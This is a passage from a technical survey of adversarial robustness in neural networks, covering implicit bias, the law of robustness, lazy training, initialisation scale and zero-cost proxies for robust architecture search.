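Robustness at the training inputs matters less than robustness at new ones. Frei and colleagues therefore replace the separate points with clusters. Each input is one of k cluster centres plus random noise, and all inputs in a cluster have the same label. The centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other. This setup allows the training set to be much larger than the input dimension.

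For such data, Frei and colleagues prove that gradient flow trains a two-layer ReLU network of any width to classify almost all new inputs correctly. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a single perturbation of length on the order of √(d/k) flips almost all of those decisions. A network with one thresholded unit per cluster would be just as accurate, with a flip distance above √d/8. When the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example would be robust, so the data do not make fragility unavoidable.

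A linear function shows where the fragility comes from. Its weight vector is the sum of all the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. Its output is of order one on inputs from any cluster. But its gradient has a component along every centre, so the gradient's length is of order √(k/d) and the flip distance is of order √(d/k). The function is sensitive to k directions, although only one of them matters for a given input. A ReLU network's units make it possible to avoid this, but Frei and colleagues show that the trained network remains sensitive to all k directions.

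The theorem is hard to apply at realistic sizes. For d = 3,072, its conditions allow at most nine clusters, even if the centres are perpendicular and the noise has a typical length of one. With k = 9 clusters, √(d/k) is 18, which is longer than the robust network's guaranteed flip distance of √d/8, or 6.9. The theorem therefore shows a difference in robustness between the two networks only in much higher dimensions. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters than they can prove.

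Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, describe the same mechanism in terms of individual units. They prove that gradient descent drives each hidden unit towards an average of cluster centres, even though the data contain several separately useful features. A perturbation against the averaged direction then fools the network. They also observed this averaging in experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They argue that more detailed labels can improve robustness without a change of architecture. In the cluster setting, this could mean labelling each input with its cluster and not just with one of the two classes.

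Adversarial training has an implicit bias. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) analyse linear models trained on perturbed inputs and show that this bias can strongly affect robustness on new data. The bias can come from the optimisation algorithm or the architecture. Architecture can therefore matter even on the view that training and data decide robustness, because it influences which solution training finds among the many that fit the data.

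### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A separate theorem connects robustness to size without any assumption about random weights or about the training procedure. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider any function that fits n training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. If the function belongs to a family with p adjustable parameters, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

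√(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. Fitting n labels takes only about n parameters, but the Lipschitz constant is then of order √d. To bring it down to order one, the family needs about nd parameters.

The proof starts with a single function, chosen before seeing the data, with Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs, which is the concentration of measure that Daniely used for random networks. At least one of the values +1 and −1 must therefore be very rare, occurring with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Random labels require both values at many training inputs, so the function fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²).

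A family with p parameters contains roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. The chance that any of them fits the labels is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This chance is tiny unless p is at least of order nd/L², which rearranges to the law that L is at least of order √(nd/p).

The concentration step requires inputs from a suitable distribution, such as a Gaussian, a uniform distribution on a sphere, or a mixture of these. *The Price of Robustness* (2026), which argues that classifiers need more parameters to be stable than to fit the data, notes that this assumption gives a better bound than a general-purpose one only when L is below order √d.

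Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with the MNIST experiments in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is 47 million. But the images probably vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, and with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, which has 14 million photographs. The largest robustly trained networks in 2021 had about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured accuracy under attack in the ℓ∞ norm, while the law concerns the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm.

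The law gives only a necessary condition, so a network with enough parameters can still be fragile. The thresholded network from the earlier example has 1,024 units with 3,074 parameters each, or 3.1 million in total, which is almost exactly nd. A trained network of the same width has just as many parameters, but by the theorem of Vardi and colleagues it has a much shorter flip distance. Training may therefore fail to find a robust solution even when the network is large enough to have one.

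Even as a necessary condition, the law concerns the steepest slope anywhere, not the flip distance at typical inputs. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data while its squared gradient is exponentially small on average. They add that the law applies only to functions that fit the data more closely than the noise level, so stopping training before the network fits the noise could avoid it.

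The law is little help in choosing a network's shape. It depends on the number of parameters, so it supports widening a network only because widening adds parameters. For networks with D layers, the basic version of the bound is √(nd/(Dp)), which seems to favour adding depth. But the dependence on depth nearly disappears if the product of the largest factors by which the layers can stretch a signal stays moderate, as many training methods are designed to ensure.

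The law also assumes that the weights are not extremely large. Bubeck and Sellke prove that this assumption is necessary for three-layer networks but leave the two-layer case open. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) examines that case.

### An activation function derived from training dynamics

If training is fragile because it averages features, a designer can look for an architecture in which averaging no longer pays. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, propose such a change for two-layer networks. They replace the output of each ReLU unit, max(w·x, 0), with

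max(w·x, 0)ʳ / ‖w‖^(r−1),

where r = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length one, this multiplies the ReLU output by cos^(r−1) of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. A larger r therefore weakens the response to inputs that are not well aligned with the unit.

Suppose that the positive class has six clusters with perpendicular centres of length one. A unit that points along the average of the centres has a cosine of 1/√6, or 0.41, with each of them. A unit that points along one centre has a cosine of 1 with that centre and 0 with the rest. The total response to the six centres is as follows:

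| Exponent r | Unit along the average | Unit along one centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 2.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 |

When the starting weights are very small, a unit with a positive output weight first turns in the direction that increases its response to the positive examples relative to the negative ones, and grows only later. With ReLU it turns toward the average, and with r = 3 toward a single centre. The tie at r = 2 explains why Min and Vidal's analysis requires an exponent of at least 3.

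The resulting classifiers provably differ greatly in robustness. With k clusters and little noise, the averaging classifier's prediction flips at a distance of about 1/√k, which is 0.32 for ten clusters. The prediction of the classifier with separate units for each cluster flips at about 0.71, whatever k is.

It is only a conjecture that training reaches these two classifiers. Min and Vidal prove a weaker statement about the early phase of training, for a training set of the exact cluster centres. With ReLU, a positive unit that is close to the average direction stays close to it. With r of at least 3, a unit that starts some distance from that direction gets no closer.

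Simulations support the conjecture. Min and Vidal trained networks with 2,000 hidden units on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, starting from weights with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷. The ReLU networks learned the two class averages, while the networks with r = 3 learned all ten cluster centres and resisted much larger perturbations.

The experiments on real images are further from the theory. In one, Min and Vidal trained networks of width 500 to classify MNIST digits as even or odd, so that each digit forms a natural cluster within its class. This time they used He initialisation with ordinary variance. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks increased with r, and accuracy on unperturbed digits was slightly higher than with ReLU. However, the units did not learn individual digits, so the cluster model does not fully explain the gain. Min and Vidal suspect the gain arose because the hidden signals varied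 in more independent directions when r was larger.

The advantage also appeared when the networks had to identify the digit, and in a test on photographs from the Caltech256 collection. In the photograph test, an existing deep network first converted each image into a list of features, and only the two-layer classifier on top used the new activation. The experiments therefore do not show whether using the new activation throughout a deep network would help.

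The theory of untrained networks predicts that this activation is less robust than ReLU. In the formula for wide two-layer networks, the median flip distance for inputs of length √d is 0.67·√(2r − 1)/r, which falls from 0.67 for ReLU (r = 1) to 0.58 for r = 2 and 0.50 for r = 3. Removing the constant part of the output does not change the order. Training on clustered data reverses this ranking, so a designer who relied on the theory would have chosen ReLU, the less robust option after training.

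### What the starting weights can still decide

Researchers who study random networks can fairly reply that the theorems about implicit bias cover very little of practical deep learning. Those theorems apply to two-layer networks trained on nearly perpendicular points or clusters, while the theorems about random networks cover many layers and any fixed input. Vardi and colleagues list deeper networks as an open problem. No one has yet proved that a deep network trained on photographs is fragile because of its implicit bias.

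The results of Vardi and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues hold from any starting weights once the training loss is low enough, so it is less fair to object that these theorems also depend on the starting weights. The starting weights can still affect whether training reaches a low enough loss and which of several possible solutions it finds. For example, if the networks have no biases, both the unthresholded and the averaging network satisfy the first-order conditions, but their flip distances differ by a factor of 1.4. The theorem's upper bound covers both, so it does not show which starting weights lead to the better one. Min and Vidal's analysis of their activation depends more directly on the starting weights, because it assumes that they are very small.

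The theorems also describe a limit that training approaches extremely slowly. To get close to it, Vardi and colleagues raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps and trained until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. Ordinary training stops long before that, and a network trained in the lazy regime may still be far from the limit.

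## How much of the random starting point survives training

The theory of random networks applies best to lazy training, because the weights stay close to their random starting values. Even then, the random network's fragility survives everywhere only if training adds little to the output compared with the random starting function. If training adds much more, fragility can still remain in directions that the training data do not cover. The size of the starting weights matters in those directions, although it had no effect on the flip distances of untrained ReLU networks.

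### Fragility under lazy training

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, study a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden units and inputs of length one. Its output is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aₛ max(wₛ·x, 0).

Each output weight aₛ is randomly set to +1 or −1 and stays fixed, and the coordinates of each wₛ start as independent standard normal variables. Training may move each wₛ by at most C₀/√m, where C₀ is a constant. This is small compared with the starting length of wₛ, which is about √d. With d = 784 pixels, m = 10,000 units and C₀ = 10, this limit is 0.1, or about 0.4% of the starting length.

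For any input chosen before the weights are drawn, with high probability, a single step of order 1/√d along the input gradient flips the decision of every network within the permitted range. Like the proofs for random networks, the proof compares the size of the output with the length of the gradient. Before training, the output has a typical size of 0.7 and the gradient has a length of about √(d/2). Moving the weights within the permitted range changes each unit's signal by at most C₀/√m, and therefore the output by at most C₀. It also adds at most C₀ to the length of the gradient. Only about C₀√m units switch on or off, and their effect becomes negligible compared with √d as the width grows. The gradient therefore keeps a length of at least √d/4, and the output stays bounded.

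The theorem applies to all networks in the range at once, so it covers those produced by either ordinary or adversarial training. Therefore, for any distribution of unit-length inputs, perturbations of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, cause errors on at least 90% of inputs.

The theorem implies little about networks of realistic size. The width must be at least d^2.4 and at most exp(d^0.24), apart from unspecified constants. If these constants were one, the minimum width for a 784-pixel image would be about 9 million and the maximum about 140. No width would satisfy both limits until d reached about 3 million. The size of C₀ also matters. With C₀ = 10 and d = 784, the output could be as large as 10 while the gradient starts at about 20, so the argument would not rule out a flip distance of half the input's length.

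Wang and colleagues' experiments are more informative. They trained networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in images of 25 to 784 pixels, and stopped training if any unit's weights moved too far from their random starting values. Every network had a test error below 1%. The smallest gradient step that flipped a decision still shrank as 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels, as it does in random networks. But the step grew as they raised C₀, which sets the limit on weight movement, from 10 to 40.

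They then used adversarial training, and after each step moved any weights outside the permitted range back into it. At a width of 1,000 and C₀ = 10, robust accuracy dropped sharply at a perturbation size of about 5/√d, or 18% of the length of a 784-pixel image vector. The typical flip distance of an untrained network of this kind is 0.67/√d, or 2.4%. The dependence on d therefore survived training, but the constant multiplying it, which a designer would need to compare architectures, grew about sevenfold.

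Robustness also appeared suddenly as the weights were allowed to move further from their starting values. For perturbations of length 0.2 on 784-pixel images, robust accuracy was zero when the movement limit was well below a threshold of about 25/√m, where m is the network's width, and the networks could resist all the attacks when the limit was just above it. At a width of 1,000, the threshold is 0.79, or 2.8% of the starting length of a unit's weight vector. Such small movements can be enough because their effects add up across units. A perturbation of 0.2 changes the random part of the output by at most about 4, whereas moving every unit by 25/√m can change the output by up to 12.5.

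### Why a robust network can lie close to the start

*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) proves an apparently opposite result. If a two-layer ReLU network is wide enough, adversarial training brings its loss on perturbed training inputs below any chosen ε while the weights stay close to their starting values throughout.

The proof begins with a robust function, Σ yᵢ q(xᵢ·x), where the sum runs over the n training inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The polynomial q(xᵢ·x) is close to one when x is near xᵢ and close to zero when x is near any other training input, so the function gives the correct label throughout a small ball around each training input. Zhang and colleagues show that some network near the random start approximates this function. Near the start, a network's output is almost linear in its weights, so the loss is almost convex and gradient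 descent does nearly as well as the best network in the neighbourhood.

The table compares the assumptions of the two theorems. R is a polynomial in (n/ε)^(1/γ), and γ measures how well separated the training inputs are.

| | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted movement, relative to a unit's starting length | C₀/√(md) | R/(m^(1/6)√d) |
| Typical output before training | 0.7 | m^(−1/3) |
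| Largest change in the output through training | C₀ | R |
| Width | d^2.4 to exp(d^0.24) | at least a polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/γ) |
| Data | any inputs of length one | well-separated training inputs |
| Inputs covered | any input chosen before drawing the weights | training inputs only |

Both theorems can hold because they allow the weights to move different distances from their starting values. Multiplying the hidden weights and biases of Zhang's network by √m, where m is the width, gives the weights the same starting scale as Wang's and leaves every decision unchanged. On this scale, Zhang's weights may move R·m^(1/3)/C₀ times as far as Wang's, which is 100R/C₀ times as far at a width of one million.

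Training moves the weights only slightly relative to their size in both networks, but the effect on the output differs greatly. In Zhang's network, the random starting function and its gradient shrink towards zero as the width grows, while training can still change the output by up to R. In Wang's network, the random function keeps its size at every width, and training can add only a bounded amount to it. Knowing that the weights stay close to their initial values is therefore not enough to determine robustness without also knowing the scale of the initial output.

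The required width of Zhang's network depends on how far apart the training inputs are. If δ is the smallest distance between two training inputs and ρ is the perturbation size, γ can be at most δ(δ − 2ρ). Under the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues, random inputs in high dimensions are about 1.22 apart. With ρ = 0.05, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, (n/ε)^(1/γ) is about 800. If two training inputs are only 0.3 apart, it is about 10⁶⁷.

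Wang's theorem also applies to training inputs if they are chosen before the weights are drawn. Within Wang's range, adversarial training must therefore fail even on most of its training data, so the conflict can't be explained by the fact that Zhang's theorem covers only training inputs.

Wang and colleagues suspect that *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* wrongly assumes that a robust network exists near the random starting point. Their theorem rules out such a network when the initial output is of order one, while the theorem of Zhang and colleagues shows that one exists when the initial output is small enough. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) lists the initial weight norm, the learning rate and the last layer's weights among the factors that affect whether training is lazy or learns features.

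### Directions that the training data never reach

Random weights can also survive when training changes the network a great deal. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) assume that all inputs lie in a subspace P with d − ℓ dimensions. The full input space has d dimensions, so there are ℓ directions perpendicular to P in which the inputs don't vary. For example, if one pixel is black in every image, the direction that brightens only this pixel is perpendicular to P.

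Let N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(wᵢ·x, 0) be a two-layer network with m hidden units, fixed output weights uᵢ = ±1/√m and starting weights of variance 1/d. For a training input xⱼ, the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a multiple of xⱼ, so every gradient step adds a linear combination of training inputs to wᵢ. These inputs all lie in the subspace P, so training never changes the component of wᵢ perpendicular to P.

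These frozen components have no effect on the data. At an input x₀ in P, they contribute nothing to wᵢ·x₀, so they influence neither the output nor which units are active. They thus remain random and independent of everything that the network has learned. But they do contribute to the input gradient. If k units are active at x₀, the part of the gradient perpendicular to P is a sum of k independent random vectors, and its length is close to

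√(kℓ/(md)).

When half of the units are active and nine-tenths of the directions lie outside P, the part of the untrained network's gradient that survives training has a length of 0.67. The whole gradient has a length of 0.71, so nearly all of it survives.

After training, the flip distance perpendicular to P is therefore, to first order, the trained output divided by the random gradient. An output of 5 gives a distance of about 7.5, compared with 0.67 for an untrained network, but this is still only 27% of the length of a typical 784-pixel input. Melamed and colleagues argue that training cannot raise the outputs much further because the gradient of the usual loss falls exponentially as the outputs grow. As a result, training effectively stops once the smallest output is of order log²d.

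A large gradient does not guarantee a flip, because units may switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation from the frozen components. To flip a positive decision, they add the components of all units with negative output weights and subtract those of the others. When ℓ is much larger than m, the components are nearly perpendicular to each other, so each unit responds mainly to its own. The negative units then receive stronger signals and the positive units weaker ones. The perturbation has length at most

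8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active units whose output weight has the opposite sign to the decision. The same direction, with its sign reversed for negative decisions, works for inputs throughout P.

The constant in this bound is large. With k′ = m/4 and ℓ = 0.9d, the bound is 48 times the output, compared with 1.5 times for the first-order estimate. The theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). For a colour image with 3,072 values, this allows at most eight hidden units. The gradient result has no such limit on width.

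A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose all training inputs lie on the horizontal axis, and only one unit is active near the positive input (1, 0). Its output weight is 1 and its starting weights are 0.3 and 2, so the output at (1, 0) is initially 0.3. Training raises the first weight until the output is 1, but the second weight stays at 2 because every training input has a vertical coordinate of zero. The trained output near (1, 0) is therefore x₁ + 2x₂.

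The output reaches zero at a distance of 1 to the left along the axis and 0.5 straight down. The shortest distance in any direction is 0.45, up from 0.15 before training. Training therefore made the network more robust, but the vertical direction is still weaker than the horizontal one. If the second weight had started at 0.2 instead of 2, the vertical distance would be 5 and the shortest distance 0.98.

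### Whether real attacks use these directions

Real images only approximately satisfy the assumption that data lie in a linear subspace. According to Melamed and colleagues, 95% of the variance lies in 153 of 784 directions for MNIST and in 216 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The other directions contain some variance, so training still changes the weights there, but slowly. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) adds that the number of directions without data cannot be calculated exactly for real datasets.

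Several experiments have measured the directions of actual attacks. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that for data on circles in spaces with up to 500 extra dimensions, nearly all adversarial perturbations were within 20° of perpendicular to the data. This is weak evidence in the highest dimensions, where almost every random direction would also be that close to perpendicular.

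*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) found that adversarial perturbations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were nearly perpendicular to the set of natural images, which it approximated with a compressing network. When the experimenters split a perturbation of a handwritten 8 into two parts, the large perpendicular part was hard to interpret. The small part along the set of images darkened the strokes that distinguish an 8 from a 2.

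But frozen random weights cannot be the whole explanation. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) ranks input directions by how much the training data vary along them. The directions of greatest variation contributed very little to adversarial perturbations, as the subspace theory predicts. But individual directions in the middle of the ranking contributed more than individual directions at the bottom. Training can change the weights along the middle directions because the data vary there.

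### The initial weight norm as a design choice

If the frozen components cause fragility, a designer can make them smaller at the start. Melamed and colleagues prove that if the starting weights have standard deviation β, the gradient perpendicular to P has length at most β√(2kℓ/m). With β = 1/(d√2), this length is at most 1/√d, so for an output of order one, the estimated flip distance in these directions is as large as the input. For 784 pixels, this means starting with weights about 40 times smaller than usual.

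In an untrained ReLU network, the scale of the weights cancels out of the flip distance. After training, the scale no longer cancels, because training adjusts the output to the size the labels require but does not rescale the frozen part of the gradient.

Another remedy is ℓ2 regularisation, which adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With learning rate η, each step multiplies the frozen components by 1 − ηλ, while the loss maintains the weights needed to fit the data. After T steps, the frozen components have shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^T, as if they had started smaller. If η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, about 11,000 steps reduce them to a third of their initial size.

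Melamed and colleagues tested both remedies on seven points along a line in the plane. When they trained all layers of a network with 100 hidden units and default starting weights, the decision boundary passed close to the points in the direction perpendicular to the line. Dividing the starting weights by three, or adding the penalty, moved the boundary much further away. A five-layer network behaved the same way, although the theorems cover only two layers.

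They also attacked three-layer networks trained on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. When they reduced the starting weights of the first layer, unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the 32 dimensions needed larger perturbations, but attacks within those dimensions needed about the same. Smaller starting weights therefore do not reduce any fragility that training creates within the dimensions containing the data, such as the kind that Vardi and colleagues attribute to implicit bias.

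*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* measures the effect of initialisation by accuracy under attack. Unlike the perturbation stability of Zhu and colleagues, accuracy does not change when the output is rescaled. Most of the experiments use graph neural networks to classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. The attacker added or removed links, up to 40% of the original number. Larger starting variances made the attacks more successful, and accuracy differed by 5% to 15% between variances when the attacker could change 30% or 40% of the links.

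The largest effect appeared in a network trained on MNIST. Four initialisation methods gave similar accuracy on unperturbed digits, but at a perturbation size of 0.1 the best and worst differed by about 60%. (The abstract gives a maximum of 50%.)

The accompanying theorem cannot explain a gap of this size. It bounds the change in the output by ε times a product over the layers, with the factor

2^t ‖W₀‖ + 2^(t+1) ‖W*‖

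for each layer. Here t is the number of training epochs, W₀ is the layer's starting weight matrix, and W* is the solution that gradient descent approaches. The proof assumes that the slope of the loss changes at a limited rate, so that each step can at most double the distance to W*. After 100 epochs, 2^t is about 10³⁰. Even setting W₀ to zero would reduce the factor only by a third if the two norms were equal. The theorem also treats W* as given, although the starting weights can influence which solution training finds.

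The frozen components are a more plausible explanation for the MNIST result, because there are many directions in which these images hardly vary. They are less relevant to the graph experiments, where the attacker changes links rather than inputs in a fixed subspace.

In the graph networks, accuracy under attack also depended on training time. It rose and then fell as the number of epochs increased, while accuracy on unperturbed data levelled off. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* recommends stopping training near the peak in accuracy under attack. It also warns that starting with all weights at zero usually leads to poor learning, so the initial weights cannot be made arbitrarily small.

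*1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications* (Juston, Norris and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose construction guarantees that the output never changes by more than the input. These constructions rescale the weights, so the variance of the initial output depends only on the dimensions of the weight matrices, not on the variance chosen for the starting weights. In deep networks, the initial output always decays towards zero.

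### Trained and untrained networks compared

De Palma and colleagues made an early direct comparison of a small residual network before and after ordinary training. The network learned to tell odd digits from even ones on MNIST, and to separate airplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships from automobiles, cats, dogs, horses and trucks on CIFAR-10. Training lasted 15 and 25 epochs, and training accuracy exceeded 98% in all cases.

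Training hardly changed the median ℓ1 flip distance on MNIST images, but with the same architecture it reduced the distance on CIFAR-10 images by a factor of about three. The network therefore lost much of its initial robustness on CIFAR-10. Training also reduced the distance at images of random pixels for both tasks.

De Palma and colleagues suggest that MNIST digits are easier to place far from a decision boundary because they have a uniform background and similar size. The CIFAR-10 networks also overfitted, with a 16.3% gap between training and test performance, and may have relied on noise-like signals. The comparison covers only one architecture, so it cannot show whether training preserves an ordering of architectures. But a threefold change is large enough to reverse most of the differences that the theory predicts.

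Random fragility provably survives training in full in one case. A random network generates the labels, and Bayesian inference then selects another network of the same kind that fits them. Averaged over the possible labels, the selected network has the same distribution as an untrained one, and therefore the same distribution of flip distances. De Palma and colleagues conjecture that a more general result for trained networks would require labels that look typical of a random network. It is far from clear that the labels of photographs meet this condition.

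### Theories that follow the network through training

A theory of the whole training process could let researchers calculate what survives instead of assuming it. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyzes adversarial training from very small starting weights, on data that contain both robust and non-robust features. At first, the network learns the non-robust features, much as it would in ordinary training. Once these are strong enough for the attacker to exploit, they stop growing, while the robust features continue to grow. The order in which the network learns features thus depends on the data and the attack, and the starting weights mainly need to be small.

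Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, study the limits of large width and depth during training. Their networks have shortcut connections but no activation functions. For a network with L layers of width n, they multiply each layer's contribution by 1/√L and the output by 1/n. The 1/n factor allows wide networks to learn features.

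The first gradient step ends the independence between layers. Zhang and Hayou nevertheless prove that, after any fixed number of steps, the output approaches the same limit as width n and depth L grow, regardless of their ratio, with an error at most of order 1/√n + 1/√L. This holds if training clips its updates, which limits their size. Without clipping, the output still approaches the limit with high probability, but rare extreme values make its mean square diverge as depth increases.

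They do not study adversarial perturbations, but their model is simple enough to calculate the flip distance. Before training, the network is a random linear function, with a median flip distance of 0.67 for an input x of length √d. Now take one gradient step with learning rate η on this single input, with label y. In the limit of large width and depth, the output at any other input x′ is

2.72 · ηy · (x·x′)/d.

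The gradient of this function points along x, so the flip distance at x is √d, the length of the input. No linear function that is zero at the zero input has a larger flip distance at x. The effect of the random start vanishes as n grows, because the initial output and its gradient both shrink as 1/√n while the change from training does not.

A single training example is an easy case, since a linear function that must fit many examples can become fragile by averaging them. The limit is also the same for all large widths and depths, so it gives designers no reason to prefer one large network to another. Any difference between them would have to come from the error terms, which the theorem bounds but does not calculate.

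## Whether measurements on untrained networks predict robustness after training

A designer who cannot calculate how large networks differ can instead build each candidate with random weights, compute a score for it, and keep the candidate with the best score. This method requires no proof, but it assumes that a score measured before training predicts robustness after training.

In neural architecture search, the designer defines a set of candidate networks, called the search space, and a program looks for the best one. Judging a candidate properly takes a lot of computation because the network must be trained and then attacked. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained 6,466 small image classifiers, three times each on three datasets. This took about 107,000 GPU hours, or 1.8 hours per training run. (They are not the group behind the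 2021 bound on width.) Some search methods, such as the one in *NERO-Net* (2026), evolve the candidates. Others rely on zero-cost proxies, which are scores that usually need only the untrained weights and one small batch of images. These often take less than five seconds per candidate, according to *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2023).

### What the scores measure

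The simplest robustness score is the Frobenius norm of the input gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A smaller norm should mean a more robust network. This score is almost the same as the perturbation stability of Zhu and colleagues measured on a single network, apart from a factor that depends only on the perturbation size and the input dimension.

Other scores use the neural tangent kernel. For N images, the kernel is an N × N table. The entry for two images is the inner product of their weight gradients, which measures how much a training step on one image changes the output at the other. In lazy training, the errors on the N images split into N independent combinations, each shrinking at a rate set by one eigenvalue of the table. The smallest eigenvalue sets the slowest rate. The condition number, which is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest,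 measures how uneven the rates are.

For example, suppose the table for two images has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so the condition number is 19. Training moves the two outputs in the same direction 19 times as fast as it moves them apart, which slows learning if the images have different labels. A robustness score can use the same kind of table computed from perturbed images.

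*Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations* (Ha, Kim and Hwang, 2023) compares an untrained network that receives clean images with a slightly altered copy that receives perturbed ones. The score is high if the two have similar features, similar weight gradients, and similar weights after a training step. A high score is meant to indicate that clean and perturbed images would train the network in the same direction.

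### One score, step by step

Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, combine a kernel score with a measure of curvature. The computation has four steps:

1. Give the network random weights and choose 25 images. For each image, compute the derivatives of the output with respect to 50 sampled weights in each of 11 layers.
2. For every pair of images, take the inner product of these derivatives, layer by layer. The average over all pairs and layers is A, the mean entry of the kernel table.
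3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to an image, keep only the signs, and scale the result to length one. Move the image a distance h = 50 in this direction, compute the gradient again, and divide the change in the gradient by h. The size of the result, C, estimates how sharply the loss curves.
4. Compute the score −exp(At)·C. The constant t = 5,000,000 balances the two factors.

The best score is the one closest to zero, so a network scores well if its loss is nearly flat around the images and the weight gradients of different images are small or dissimilar. If two networks have the same C but A is 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the first and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the second, their scores are −1.6C and −4.5C, and the first network has the better score.

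### How to read a rank correlation

To test a score, researchers train many networks and compare their ranking by score with their ranking by robust accuracy. Kendall's tau is the share of network pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the score orders 75% of pairs correctly, and a tau of 0 means that it does no better than chance. Spearman's coefficient, the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, is usually larger for the same data. If the score and robust accuracy are jointly normal, a Spearman coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to a tau of 0.35, or 67% of pairs ordered correctly.

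A modest correlation can still be useful because scoring takes little compute, so a designer can score many candidates. Suppose that tau is 0.3 and that scores and robustness are jointly normal. The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates is then, on average, 1.5 standard deviations more robust than a typical candidate. The designer could expect the same result from training and attacking about nine random candidates and keeping the most robust one.

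### Tests on networks with ordinary training

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) was the first paper to measure the robustness of every network in a search space. It used NAS-Bench-201, in which each network stacks copies of a small cell with six connections. Each connection is a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, average pooling, a shortcut or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, but many are equivalent, leaving 6,466 distinct networks. Only the cell varies, so the search space cannot be used to test predictions about layer width or the number of cells.

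All the networks had received ordinary training. Jung and colleagues attacked them with four methods, using ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. FGSM takes a single gradient step, PGD takes many small ones, and APGD also adapts the step size. Square Attack searches at random without using gradients.

They then computed two scores on untrained and trained networks: the norm of the input gradient, and the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. On CIFAR-10, both scores agreed well with the ranking under FGSM and under small perturbations from the other attacks. The agreement broke down for larger perturbations, especially under APGD.

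One possible reason is that gradients and curvature describe the network only close to the image. Feng and colleagues suggest another reason, that strong attacks reduce these networks' accuracy to nearly zero, leaving little difference to rank them by. Their own score had a tau of 0.38 for all four attacks at a perturbation size of 0.1/255, but did not correlate with accuracy under strong APGD or Square attacks. The correlation at 0.1/255 is also weak evidence about robustness, because such a small perturbation probably changes few decisions. Ranking the networks by robust accuracy should therefore give nearly the same order as ranking them by clean accuracy (accuracy on unperturbed images).

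Parameter count cannot explain all the differences in robustness between these networks. Jung and colleagues compared 408 networks that had exactly two 3 × 3 convolutions per cell, no 1 × 1 convolutions, and therefore the same number of parameters. The networks' accuracy, averaged over the attacks, ranged from 21% to 40%. A good score could therefore give a designer information that parameter count does not.

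*An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper, 2023) tested 15 scores on the same networks. Scores that measure how differently a network responds to different images had the highest rank correlations with robustness, along with simple baselines such as parameter count. The paper plots only the absolute values of the correlations, so the plots do not show whether a smaller input gradient went with more robustness or less.

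They also trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict accuracy from the scores. The table gives the forest's R² on CIFAR-10 for a perturbation size of 1/255. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than predicting the average for every network, and a negative value means worse.

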